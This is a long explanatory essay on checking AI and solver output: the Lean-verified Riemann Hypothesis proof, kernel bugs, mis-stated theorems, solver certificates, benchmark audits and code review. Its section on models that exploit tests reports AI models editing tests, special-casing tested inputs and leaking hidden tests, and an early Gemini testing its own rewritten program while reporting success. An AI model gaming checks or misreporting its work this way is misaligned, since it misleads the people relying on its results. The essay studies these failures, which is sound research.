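Such statements need care. For example, ordinary mathematics leaves $\zeta(1)$ undefined, but Lean gives every function a value at every input, so the statement excludes $s = 1$.

According to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, OpenAI announced on 6 October 2026 that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, the mathematician at Anthropic who found the full proof, says he began his own work with Claude the same day. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) dates the decisive idea to 15 November. A day later, the proof also covered the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends the claim to related functions called Dirichlet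 L-functions. In a note quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says he steered the work towards a promising analogy and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

Alpöge released the proof on 20 November as 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Understanding AI estimates that this is more Lean than people have ever written. Nobody could have refereed it in the usual way, and Alpöge admitted that it used methods he did not fully understand.

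One day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof in a joint declaration. The Lean Focused Research Organization, a non-profit that develops the language, and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed the declaration. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, kept a public log of the checks. The results below are as of 22 November and come from accounts of that log by Head Topics and by ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*.

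| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling the library | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
| Rebuilding it on an isolated machine | The same proof file, byte for byte (over 61.5 billion bytes) |
| Lean's own kernel | Accepted every file separately; a run on the whole exported proof was unfinished |
| nanoda | Accepted the whole exported proof in 27 minutes 42 seconds |
| con-leche | Accepted the whole exported proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds |
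| lean4lean | Accepted every file, five of them only after Sutherland raised a limit on computing steps |

One checker took just over three minutes to check a proof that had taken about six weeks to find. The full process took longer because somebody first had to compile and export the library. According to TASR's *Experti potvrdili dôkaz Riemannovej hypotézy matematika L. Alpögeho*, dozens of people rebuilt it independently. Still, the whole effort took about a day, for one of the most famous open problems in mathematics.

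Lean is a general programming language as well as a proof assistant, so compiling a stranger's project means trusting far more than the kernel. cr.yp.to's *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) warned that malicious code anywhere in a Lean project could compromise its verification or destroy files. According to Mint, citing the joint declaration, the verifiers reduced this risk by running the checkers on an exported file, which holds the proof as data and cannot execute anything.

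The verifiers also had to check that the proof, even if valid, did not prove a different statement. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that two comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was the same as the one in Mathlib. Neither Claude nor Alpöge had written the Mathlib statement, so neither could have made it easier to prove. Sutherland then listed the axioms that the five main theorems depended on. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and an author can add new ones, including the Riemann Hypothesis. The list contained only Lean's three standard axioms, which nearly all of Mathlib uses.

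Reports differ on which checkers come with a soundness proof, meaning a formal proof that the checker cannot accept a false theorem. Mint and ENTER.CO both list con-leche, but Mint adds con-ron and ENTER.CO adds nanoda. Mint's list is more likely to be right because it follows the joint declaration closely. A soundness proof for a Lean checker must assume something beyond Lean's logic, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent logic of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. The proof usually also assumes that the compiler and processor work correctly.

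After the proof was certified, the Clay Mathematics Institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The prize rules, which he said the institute had drawn up "in a pre-AI era", require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute's website still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November.

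General acceptance of a proof partly means that people understand it, which the kernel does not test. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understood it yet. Later, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, not counting comments and blank lines. They also released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemannsche Vermutung* (2026) reports that Sutherland and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran independent checks on the shorter proof and found no errors.

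Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes several attempts to explain the argument in ordinary mathematical language. Rubinstein has set out its core in 15 steps. Two other accounts run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages, but AI systems wrote much of both, and nobody has fully reviewed them. Srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that a Zagreb team led by Siniša Slijepčević has published another account, made with its own AI tools. These explanations are harder to check than the proof itself, because the kernel can confirm that a theorem follows, but a person has to judge whether 1,000 pages of prose explain the same argument clearly.

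Alpöge had said that his work with Claude filled more than 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure. On 23 November he admitted that it was a joke and apologised. The claim confused people, but it had no bearing on whether the Lean file was valid, which could be checked with little trust in the author.

### False proofs that checkers accepted

The kernel can fail too. In July 2026, both Lean and a second checker accepted a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which remains open. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The supposed disproof relied on faults in the software rather than on a number that fails to reach 1. Separately, people working with Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq. Developers have since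 repaired all these faults.

A single bug of this kind can let a kernel accept any statement. In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a kernel that accepts a proof that 0 equals 1 will also accept proofs of the Collatz conjecture and its negation. Even a small bug can have this effect if somebody can trigger it.

Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues (2020) reported in *Coq Coq Correct!* that people had found about one critical bug per year in Coq's kernel. Most proofs in those years came from people trying to prove true theorems, who had no reason to use the faulty code. An AI system that searches for anything the kernel will accept has no tendency to avoid it. The older record therefore measures the kernel's reliability on ordinary outputs, while the Collatz case and the Rocq bugs are better evidence about outputs that a search has selected for passing.

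The usual reply is that several kernels are unlikely to fail together. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another written in a different language. *Understanding AI* likewise concludes that the Riemann proof could be wrong only if every checker had an unnoticed bug. This is right about the logical steps, but how reassuring it is depends on the checkers' independence.

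Suppose that each of two kernels accepts one false proof in 10,000. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false proof once in 100 million. If half of each kernel's errors come from a shared mistake, the rate is about once in 20,000. Writing the kernels in different programming languages prevents some shared mistakes, such as a fault in one compiler, but it doesn't help if both programmers misread the same rule or copied the same shortcut.

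In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran 27 programs, each written separately to the same specification, on a million inputs each. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Students wrote the programs, which had nothing to do with logic, so the result doesn't give a rate of shared failures for proof checkers. But the Collatz case shows that acceptance by two checkers is not conclusive.

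The evidence for the Riemann proof is much stronger than that. More checkers accepted it, and at least one of them has its own soundness proof. Checkers then accepted a version less than a hundredth as long, and an accidental fault in the original would probably not have survived that rewriting. However, Claude helped write both versions, so they are less independent than proofs by two unconnected people.

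Mathematicians would also have been less suspicious of a false proof of the Riemann Hypothesis than of a disproof of the Collatz conjecture. They widely expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be true, whereas a Collatz disproof would have astonished most of them and made them look for a fault.

None of this gives an error rate for kernels, because nobody knows how many false proofs people and AI systems have submitted or whether others have passed unnoticed. The known failures show that kernels have accepted false proofs and that a determined search can find such cases. The Riemann case shows that a check on this scale is possible when dozens of specialists set aside their other work to help, which they won't do for an ordinary theorem.

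### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The kernel accepts a valid proof of any statement, even a useless one. For example, the statement "every prime number that is also a perfect square is larger than a million" is true and easy to prove because no prime is a perfect square, but it gives no information about large numbers. A formal statement can become useless in the same way if a mistake makes its conditions impossible to satisfy.

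Other mistakes come from the proof assistant's conventions. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative. Someone who translates a school problem about debts into Lean may therefore write a theorem that looks right but doesn't match the problem.

*miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, by Azim Ospanov, Farzan Farnia and Roozbeh Yousefzadeh (2025), measures how common these mismatches are in miniF2F, a set of 488 competition and textbook problems that researchers had used for years to test AI provers. Each problem has an English wording and a formal statement. The paper compares the two versions of every problem and reports discrepancies in more than half. It also tests AI systems on translating the English wording into Lean and proving the result, with credit given only if the proof answers the original question. The best combination of systems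 succeeded on about 36% of the problems, while published success rates of 97% for translating and 69% for proving would have suggested about 67%.

The audited problems were short, most mathematicians would agree on their meaning, and many people had used the set before anybody checked it thoroughly. Some of the discrepancies were not serious, because the formal version only simplified the problem. But the audit suggests that errors in statements are far more common than errors in kernels.

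A formal statement can also match the written problem and still differ from the problem that was intended. In late 2025, Aristotle, an AI system made by the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of problem 124 on a website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions. The proof was valid and the formal statement matched the website's wording, but that wording described an easier problem than the one Erdős and three colleagues had posed in a 1996 paper.

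If the definitions it uses already exist, a statement takes much less time to check than a proof. The Riemann Hypothesis fits in a few lines because Mathlib's contributors had already defined complex numbers and the zeta function and proved many facts about them. Someone working in a newer field may need to write the definitions first, and a mistake in any of them changes what the theorem means. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard has long opposed trusting AI to formalise definitions. Buzzard (2025) illustrates how much work they can take with a theorem that the mathematician Peter Scholze challenged the Lean community to formalise. Fewer than ten lines of the written proof reduced the theorem to a concrete claim, whose proof took eight pages. The community formalised the eight pages in six months, but the reduction took over a year because it used concepts that the library did not yet contain.

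One way to check a definition is to derive known results from it. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were wrong, a proof about its zeros would probably not lead to the familiar results about primes. Sutherland tried this by checking whether the new proof also gave other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. Root.cz reports that mathematicians have since confirmed by machine some of its concrete consequences for the primes.

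On 29 November, Axiom Math announced an extension of Alpöge's method to a wider class of zeta functions. Its Lean proof assumes three theorems from the literature as axioms. An independent check confirmed that the proof compiles and uses only those three extra assumptions. Someone still has to compare each axiom with the published theorem it stands for, because Lean's kernel will accept the result even if an axiom is slightly stronger than the published theorem.

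### Results without a formal proof

OpenAI's release of October 2026 included many results that no proof-checking kernel had verified. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), the manuscripts came from the model behind OpenAI's earlier claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Counts vary, and *Understanding AI* puts the number of significant results at 706. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors.

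Manuscripts with and without a formal proof look alike to a reader, but those without one take much more work to check. A specialist has to follow the whole argument, whereas for a formalised result they only have to read the statement and its definitions, and a computer can do the rest. If 300 manuscripts had no formal proof and each took a specialist two weeks, checking them would take about 12 years of one person's working time, and OpenAI's model could presumably write another 300 long before then.

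Human checking is also fallible. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. After about four years of work, a panel of 12 referees said they were 99% certain the proof was correct. Hales was not satisfied and began a formal proof that a computer could check. He and his collaborators completed it in 2014, eleven years after the referees reported, and it confirmed the theorem.

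On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil revealed that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a rival draft proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, over 900 pages long, without AI. Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. They were still working through it after the Lean community had certified a proof hundreds of times longer, and thezvi notes that Masullo considers the draft far from ready. The two documents differ mainly in form, and if someone could translate Masullo's argument into Lean, a kernel would find any gap within minutes.

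Translating a proof into a formal language used to be the obstacle, because it could take far longer than writing the proof. AI systems now seem able to do much of this translation, and it is safe to let them try because the proof checker's kernel rejects bad attempts. Better systems may make more mathematics checkable, as long as people can supply reliable statements of the theorems. Checking a proof doesn't show whether the theorem was worth proving.

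### Proof logs from solvers

Solvers have produced certificates on an industrial scale for longer than language models have. One of the certifying algorithms in the LEDA library tests whether a network is planar, meaning that it can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. The certificate is such a drawing if the answer is yes, and a part of the network with one of two forbidden shapes if the answer is no. Kazimierz Kuratowski proved in 1930 that every non-planar network contains at least one of these shapes. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Eyad Alkassar and colleagues (2014) formally proved that several LEDA checkers were correct, which was much easier than proving the programs themselves correct would have been.

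SAT solvers, which work on the satisfiability problem, need longer certificates. Their formulas consist of clauses, each a list of alternatives. To support a report that no values satisfy every clause, the solver writes a log of new clauses, each of which must follow from the earlier ones in a way that is easy to check. Suppose the formula has these four clauses:

$$x \text{ or } y, \qquad x \text{ or not } y, \qquad \text{not } x \text{ or } y, \qquad \text{not } x \text{ or not } y.$$

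The log's first line is "$x$". To verify it, the checker assumes $x$ is false. The first clause then forces $y$ to be true and the second forces it to be false, which is impossible, so $x$ must be true. The second line records a contradiction. With $x$ true, the third clause forces $y$ to be true and the fourth forces it to be false, so no values satisfy all the clauses. The check requires no guessing, because forced steps alone lead to the impossibility for each line.

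*Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek, 2016) describes a proof log of almost 200 terabytes. A Pythagorean triple is three positive whole numbers, such as 3, 4 and 5, for which $a^2+b^2=c^2$. The problem is whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824 but not up to 7,825. The solver took about two days on 800 processor cores.

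The certificates for the two answers can differ greatly in size. A colouring of 7,824 numbers fits in under a thousand bytes, since each number needs only one bit. The log for 7,825 is about 200 billion times larger. The researchers also published a 68-gigabyte compressed version, from which anyone can rebuild the full log with a lot of computing. Checking a SAT log often takes about as long as solving the problem did, so the user gains trust in the answer but saves little time.

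The log proves that a formula has no solution, but somebody also has to show that the formula expresses the question about triples. Luís Cruz-Filipe, Joao Marques-Silva and Peter Schneider-Kamp did this in *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem*. Because the original problem was already mathematical, they could state it in Coq and prove that a colouring exists exactly when the formula has a solution. They also proved that the simplifications in the 2016 work were sound, and built a checker that was correct by construction.

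### Best for the model

Solvers for whole-number problems can also certify that an answer is the best one. Recall the host who wants to invite as many of five people as possible, although any two would quarrel. Adding up the limits proved only that at most 2.5 people could come, while the true maximum is one. A stronger certificate uses the fact that nobody can invite half a person. For any three of the guests, adding their three pairwise limits gives

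$$2(x_1+x_2+x_3) \le 3, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x_1+x_2+x_3 \le 1.5.$$

The number of guests who come from any group of three must be whole, so it is at most one. Five guests form ten such groups, and each guest belongs to six of them. Adding the ten new limits shows that six times the total number who come is at most 10. That total is then at most 1.67, which rounds down to 1. Anyone can check these few lines without trusting whoever found them.

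In *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, Kevin Cheung, Ambros Gleixner and Daniel Steffy (2017) designed a general format for recording proofs of integer programming results. The format records each combination of constraints, each rounding and each split into cases in exact fractions. Exactness matters because most commercial solvers calculate with rounded decimals, and a tiny error can make them discard the best answer.

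The same approach works on large routing problems. *Certification of an Optimal TSP Tour Through 85,900 Cities* (Applegate et al., 2009) presents a certificate proving that no tour through those cities is shorter than the one found. The "cities" were points that a laser had to visit when customising a computer chip, and finding the shortest tour had taken more than 136 years of processor time.

The certificate proves that the tour is the shortest for distances rounded up to whole numbers. The chip maker presumably wanted the laser to finish as soon as possible, which also depends on how quickly it speeds up, slows down and changes direction. A slightly longer tour with fewer sharp turns might take less time. The certificate does not account for this because the problem does not include acceleration.

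A solver's certificate covers only the rules the solver was given, so a missing rule can matter. For example, a hospital may ask a solver for the cheapest nursing rota that obeys its rules and receive one with a valid certificate. If nobody wrote down that two of the nurses share a car, the rota may still fail on its first day, and an unproved rota from a manager who knows the staff could be better. The hospital can check the whole certificate in a second, but it has to talk to the nurses to find the missing rule.

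### Proof-carrying code

In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula built on work with Peter Lee to apply certificates to programs from untrusted sources. One of their examples was packet filters, small programs that decide which network traffic a computer should keep. These filters run fastest inside the operating system, where a faulty one could damage everything else.

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy. For example, a filter may read only the packet in front of it and write only to its own small area of memory.
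2. The supplier sends the filter together with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The owner's computer works out from the program itself which formula must be true for the program to be safe.
4. A small checker confirms that the attached proof proves that formula. The computer can then run the filter at full speed, with no further safety checks.

The computer's owner doesn't need to know who wrote the filter. If someone alters the filter on the way, the formula changes and the old proof will normally fail. If the proof still passes, the altered filter is also safe under the policy. Finding the proof is the hard part, but the supplier only has to do it once, and every computer that installs the filter can check the proof quickly.

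The method guarantees only what the policy specifies. A filter that discards every packet never reads or writes where it shouldn't, so it can have a valid safety proof and still be useless. To rule it out, the owner would have to specify which packets the filter should keep, and for most programs no specification that complete exists.

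## Audits and field studies of tests and review for code

When code has no complete specification, programmers usually check it by testing it and asking a colleague to read it. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one, so a set of tests checks only a sample of the program's behaviour.

If testers pick inputs at random from those that users will supply, they can calculate the chance of missing a fault that occurs at a given rate. A program that fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs passes $n$ such tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. If it fails on 0.01% of inputs, it passes 1,000 tests about 90% of the time, and exposing the fault with 95% probability takes about 30,000 tests. If people run that program a million times a day, it will fail about 100 times a day.

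Programmers choose most tests by hand and favour cases that often go wrong, such as an empty list or 29 February. These tests usually expose more faults than the same number of random ones, but nobody can calculate an error rate from them. Attackers choose their inputs deliberately too, so a program that is right on 99.99% of ordinary inputs may still be easy to break into.

The formula assumes that the program's faults are unrelated to the choice of tests. This is false if the generator can see the tests. A program could store the 1,000 expected answers, return nonsense for every other input, and pass every time. Hiding the tests only partly solves this if developers trained the model by rewarding code that passed tests, because the model might learn to write code that works on typical test inputs but may fail on others.

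### Audits of two benchmarks

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a benchmark built from real faults and requests in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a written description of a problem, and has to write a fix without seeing the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others check that the fix has not broken anything else. The tests come from the original pull request, which is a proposed change that other developers can review before someone merges it into the project.

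Some of these tests rejected good fixes, so in 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers reviewing each one. The 500 problems they kept became SWE-bench Verified, which AI companies then widely used to report progress.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, published in February. It covered the 138 problems that the o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

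In 49 of these, a fix could pass the tests only if it was written in one particular way. For example, one task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type labels, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned. A working fix that used any other name failed immediately. In another 26, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a pull request that had fixed three faults.

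The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model had trouble with. If the other 362 problems had no flaws, the rate for the whole benchmark would be about 16%. The selection also made the audit much better at finding tests that reject correct code than at finding tests that accept wrong code. Weak tests make a problem look solved, so problems with weak tests would mostly have been among the 362 that OpenAI left out.

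OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had classed as almost impossible. One of them required an `edit_only` setting that the description did not specify, and the model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the setting from the project's release notes. A model that has memorized the original fix passes problems like this one, which a good programmer would fail without having seen that fix.

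OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder one, SWE-bench Pro. In July 2026, it withdrew that recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Engineers separately reviewed the flagged tasks, five to each, and judged 249 broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. Neither figure includes flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter passed.

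This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes through. The engineers named this as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent pipeline for 4.1%, which was the largest disagreement between them. This may be partly because the engineers were more willing to give a task several labels. Weak tests may also be harder to spot, because someone has to think of a wrong program that would pass.

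The scores on SWE-bench Pro are also hard to explain if every pass was earned. The best model's score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If no model could pass the broken tasks, the highest possible score would be about 73% with 200 broken tasks, or about 66% with 249. Models must therefore have passed at least 56 tasks judged broken in one of the two reviews. They may have guessed unstated requirements, benefited from weak tests or found the answers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records of past changes.

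A developer who sees good code fail an overly strict test has a reason to repair the test, but faulty code that passes a weak test can go into use without anyone having a reason to investigate.

### Code that passes but should not be merged

A project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, may reject code that passes every test. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. It hired four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written fixes, without telling them who or what had written each one. The fixes came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

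Maintainers do not always agree with one another or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had already merged. They accepted 68% of these. METR divided the AI results by this figure, so a model would score 50% if maintainers accepted 34% of its fixes.

Even after this adjustment, maintainers would not have merged about half of the fixes that passed the tests. The models' scores averaged about 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests. Some of the rejected fixes were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others did not solve the problem or broke other parts of the code.

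METR told the maintainers not to reject any AI fixes for lacking new tests, which favoured the models. But the models had only one attempt, while a human developer usually gets comments and a chance to revise. METR says better prompting could probably remove many of the problems. It also found signs that scores from maintainers were improving more slowly than scores from tests, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it left out models that had not been the best at their release. Newer models may do better on both tests and maintainer review.

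METR also had maintainers review 31 fixes that had failed the tests, and found only one problem out of 27 where the tests had rejected a fix worth merging. This can be consistent with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI's engineers asked whether a correct fix could fail the tests, while METR asked whether the fixes that did fail were any good. A badly designed test can still reject mostly bad code if most of the code it receives is bad.

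### Models that exploit tests

The models in METR's study could not see the tests, but in ordinary software work an AI agent often can, and may be able to change them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often models exploit this access. It altered tests from existing benchmarks so that they contradicted the written task. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one test requires it to report that 7 is not prime. Correct code fails such a test, so any program that passes must have violated the specification.

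GPT-5, released in August 2025, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer had been changed, although its instructions were to follow the written task and not to modify the tests. It passed only 2.9% of similarly altered tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems. Models used four methods:

- They edited the tests.
- They added a special case for the tested input, such as a line that returns "not prime" for 7.
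- They returned an object defined to count as equal to anything the test compared it with.
- They counted how often the test had called a function, and gave different answers to the same question.

Small changes in the wording of instructions had large effects. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, the strictest instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated 33% of the time. The loosest instructions told models both to follow the specification and to pass every test, which was impossible, so a model that passed the tests was not clearly disobeying. However, both models also cheated more than 85% of the time when the instructions left out the demand to pass every test.

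Each remedy was incomplete. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating but made the models worse at honest tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped models from editing them, but not from writing code that special-cased them. Letting a model stop and flag a task for a person lowered GPT-5's cheating rate on contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less. Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised honest success from 80% to 83% on average and cheating from 33% to 38%.

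These rates describe models from 2025, and later results show that hidden tests may not stay hidden. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

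| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, and METR does not consider any of them robust. Even the strictest treatment underestimates the model if the model could have honestly solved some of the tasks it cheated on, and overestimates it if METR missed some of the cheating. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

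### Human review under a heavier load

Reviewers can notice things that no test covers, but only if they have time to read the code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and controlled for other trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

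The company nearly reached its target after ten months. By then, it labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests as before. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. More of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment.

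The proportion of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, as did the rate of fixes after merging. This is some evidence that less human review did not cause obvious harm. Still, if output doubles and the same proportion goes wrong, twice as many faulty changes reach the product. The reversal rate also excludes faults that nobody has noticed and traced. Most of the AI-written code was only a few months old when the study ended, so slow problems, such as code that nobody can modify safely, had little time to appear.

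The study also covered only one company, a favourable setting with unlimited access to AI tools. Developers chose when to start using them, so the study cannot determine the exact size of the gain. No one randomly assigned changes to human or automated review, so the flat reversal rate cannot show how many faults the missing reviews would have caught.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a wider disagreement among developers about the human role in code review. Some consider human review the bottleneck that prevents AI from delivering its promised gains. The software company StrongDM has gone furthest by instructing its AI agents that people must not review code. Others think a person must remain accountable at every step. According to the study, heavy review loads can cause fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews, so keeping a human in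 the process does not guarantee that anyone reads the code properly.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. With all the tools combined, developers made 180% more commits, which are small recorded changes to code. They worked on about 50% more projects but published only about 30% more releases.

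The economists explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines AI output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, meaning that extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it. For a single stage in which code $C$ and human effort $H$ have equal weight, that elasticity gives an output of

$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 C^{-3} + \tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

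If $C$ and $H$ both start at 1, so does $Y$. Doubling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by about 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. The equal weights are for illustration, but output has a ceiling whenever the elasticity is below 1 and people still do part of the work.

The human effort in this model includes reviewing, combining changes and preparing a release. The results fit the idea that checking limits output, but they do not separate checking from the other work.

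### Proofs about programs

A proof can cover every input that the specification mentions, which no set of tests can do. In slides from June 2026, Lean describes how a general-purpose AI system converted zlib, a widely used library for compressing files, from the language C to Lean. The new version passed the existing test suite, and the AI also proved a theorem about it. For any data $d$, compression level $\ell$ and size limit $m$,

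$$|d| \le m \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d,\ell),\,m) = d.$$

If you compress any file no larger than the limit and then decompress it, you get the original back. There are about $10^{241}$ different 100-byte files, so tests could try only a tiny fraction of them.

The theorem does not cover everything users want. A "compressor" that returned every file unchanged would satisfy it, if the decompressor did the same. The theorem also does not require the output to be in a format other programs can read. Passing the old test suite is better evidence of both compression and compatibility, even though the suite covers only a sample of files.

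A programmer later tested the Lean library by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any made it crash. He found two bugs. One was in the code that reads archive files, which a malicious archive could cause to run out of memory. Nobody had written a specification for that code or proved anything about it. The other was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. It was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs need to run, and the proof relied on the assumption that the runtime worked.

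Neither bug made the theorem false, because the proof covered the compression code and both bugs were outside it. Some programmers therefore objected to calling them bugs in proven code. Others replied that users run the whole program and are no safer if an attacker gets in through the runtime. Both groups are right, since one is describing the proof and the other the whole program. The known bugs suggest looking for others in the unproven parts of a partly verified program.

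*Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that formally verified code can still be careless or misleading. For example, a proof that a translation from Python to Lean preserves what a program does might assume that the program always finishes. Such a proof may be useless for the programs people are worried about. In another example, the writers asked an early version of Google's Gemini to write tests for a deliberately faulty sorting program. Gemini rewrote the program correctly, tested its own version, and reported that everything passed. An AI asked for a proof could make the same substitution and produce a valid proof about a program that nobody intends to use.

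The essay also discusses how much of the surrounding system a proof should describe. A program that controls a nuclear reactor depends on a compiler, a chip and the physics of the reactor. Including these in the theorem leaves fewer assumptions but makes the statement much longer, and someone has to review that statement. A talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* distinguishes the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality, and describes a difficult gap between each and the next.

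Some replies to the essay accept these problems but consider them manageable. One commenter argues that proof assistants are much closer to withstanding a hostile AI than other checkers, and that the remaining weaknesses come from a lack of effort on security. Another recommends writing software in Lean from the start, so that there is no separate translation to get wrong. An author answers that most people who program with AI will probably keep using Python and TypeScript, because the models handle them well and beginners can read them.

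Microsoft has tried a third approach with SymCrypt, its main cryptography library. Engineers write the code in ordinary Rust, a language often used for security-critical software, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean for proof. Engineers can keep using a familiar language, but the proof also depends on Aeneas translating the code correctly. This seems more practical than asking everyone to learn Lean, at least for the small, critical parts of a system that justify the extra effort.

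Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, proposes that the verifier check the answer and people check the question. This works well for the zlib theorem, because a programmer can read one line and notice that it omits the size of the output, but less well when the question runs to hundreds of pages. A commenter on the essay already follows a version of this advice, writing the main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible so that any mistakes in them are at least random.

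Cost has been another obstacle. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* explains that clients must often pay for specifications, proofs, training and sometimes new tools before they see any benefit. AI seems to be reducing the cost of the proofs. For example, Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify part of Move, a language for programs that handle digital assets. The work came to 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. That estimate is not based on a comparison project, and some of the harder proof strategies still needed human insight. People also still have to decide what to prove, and this will make up a larger share of the total cost as proofs get cheaper.

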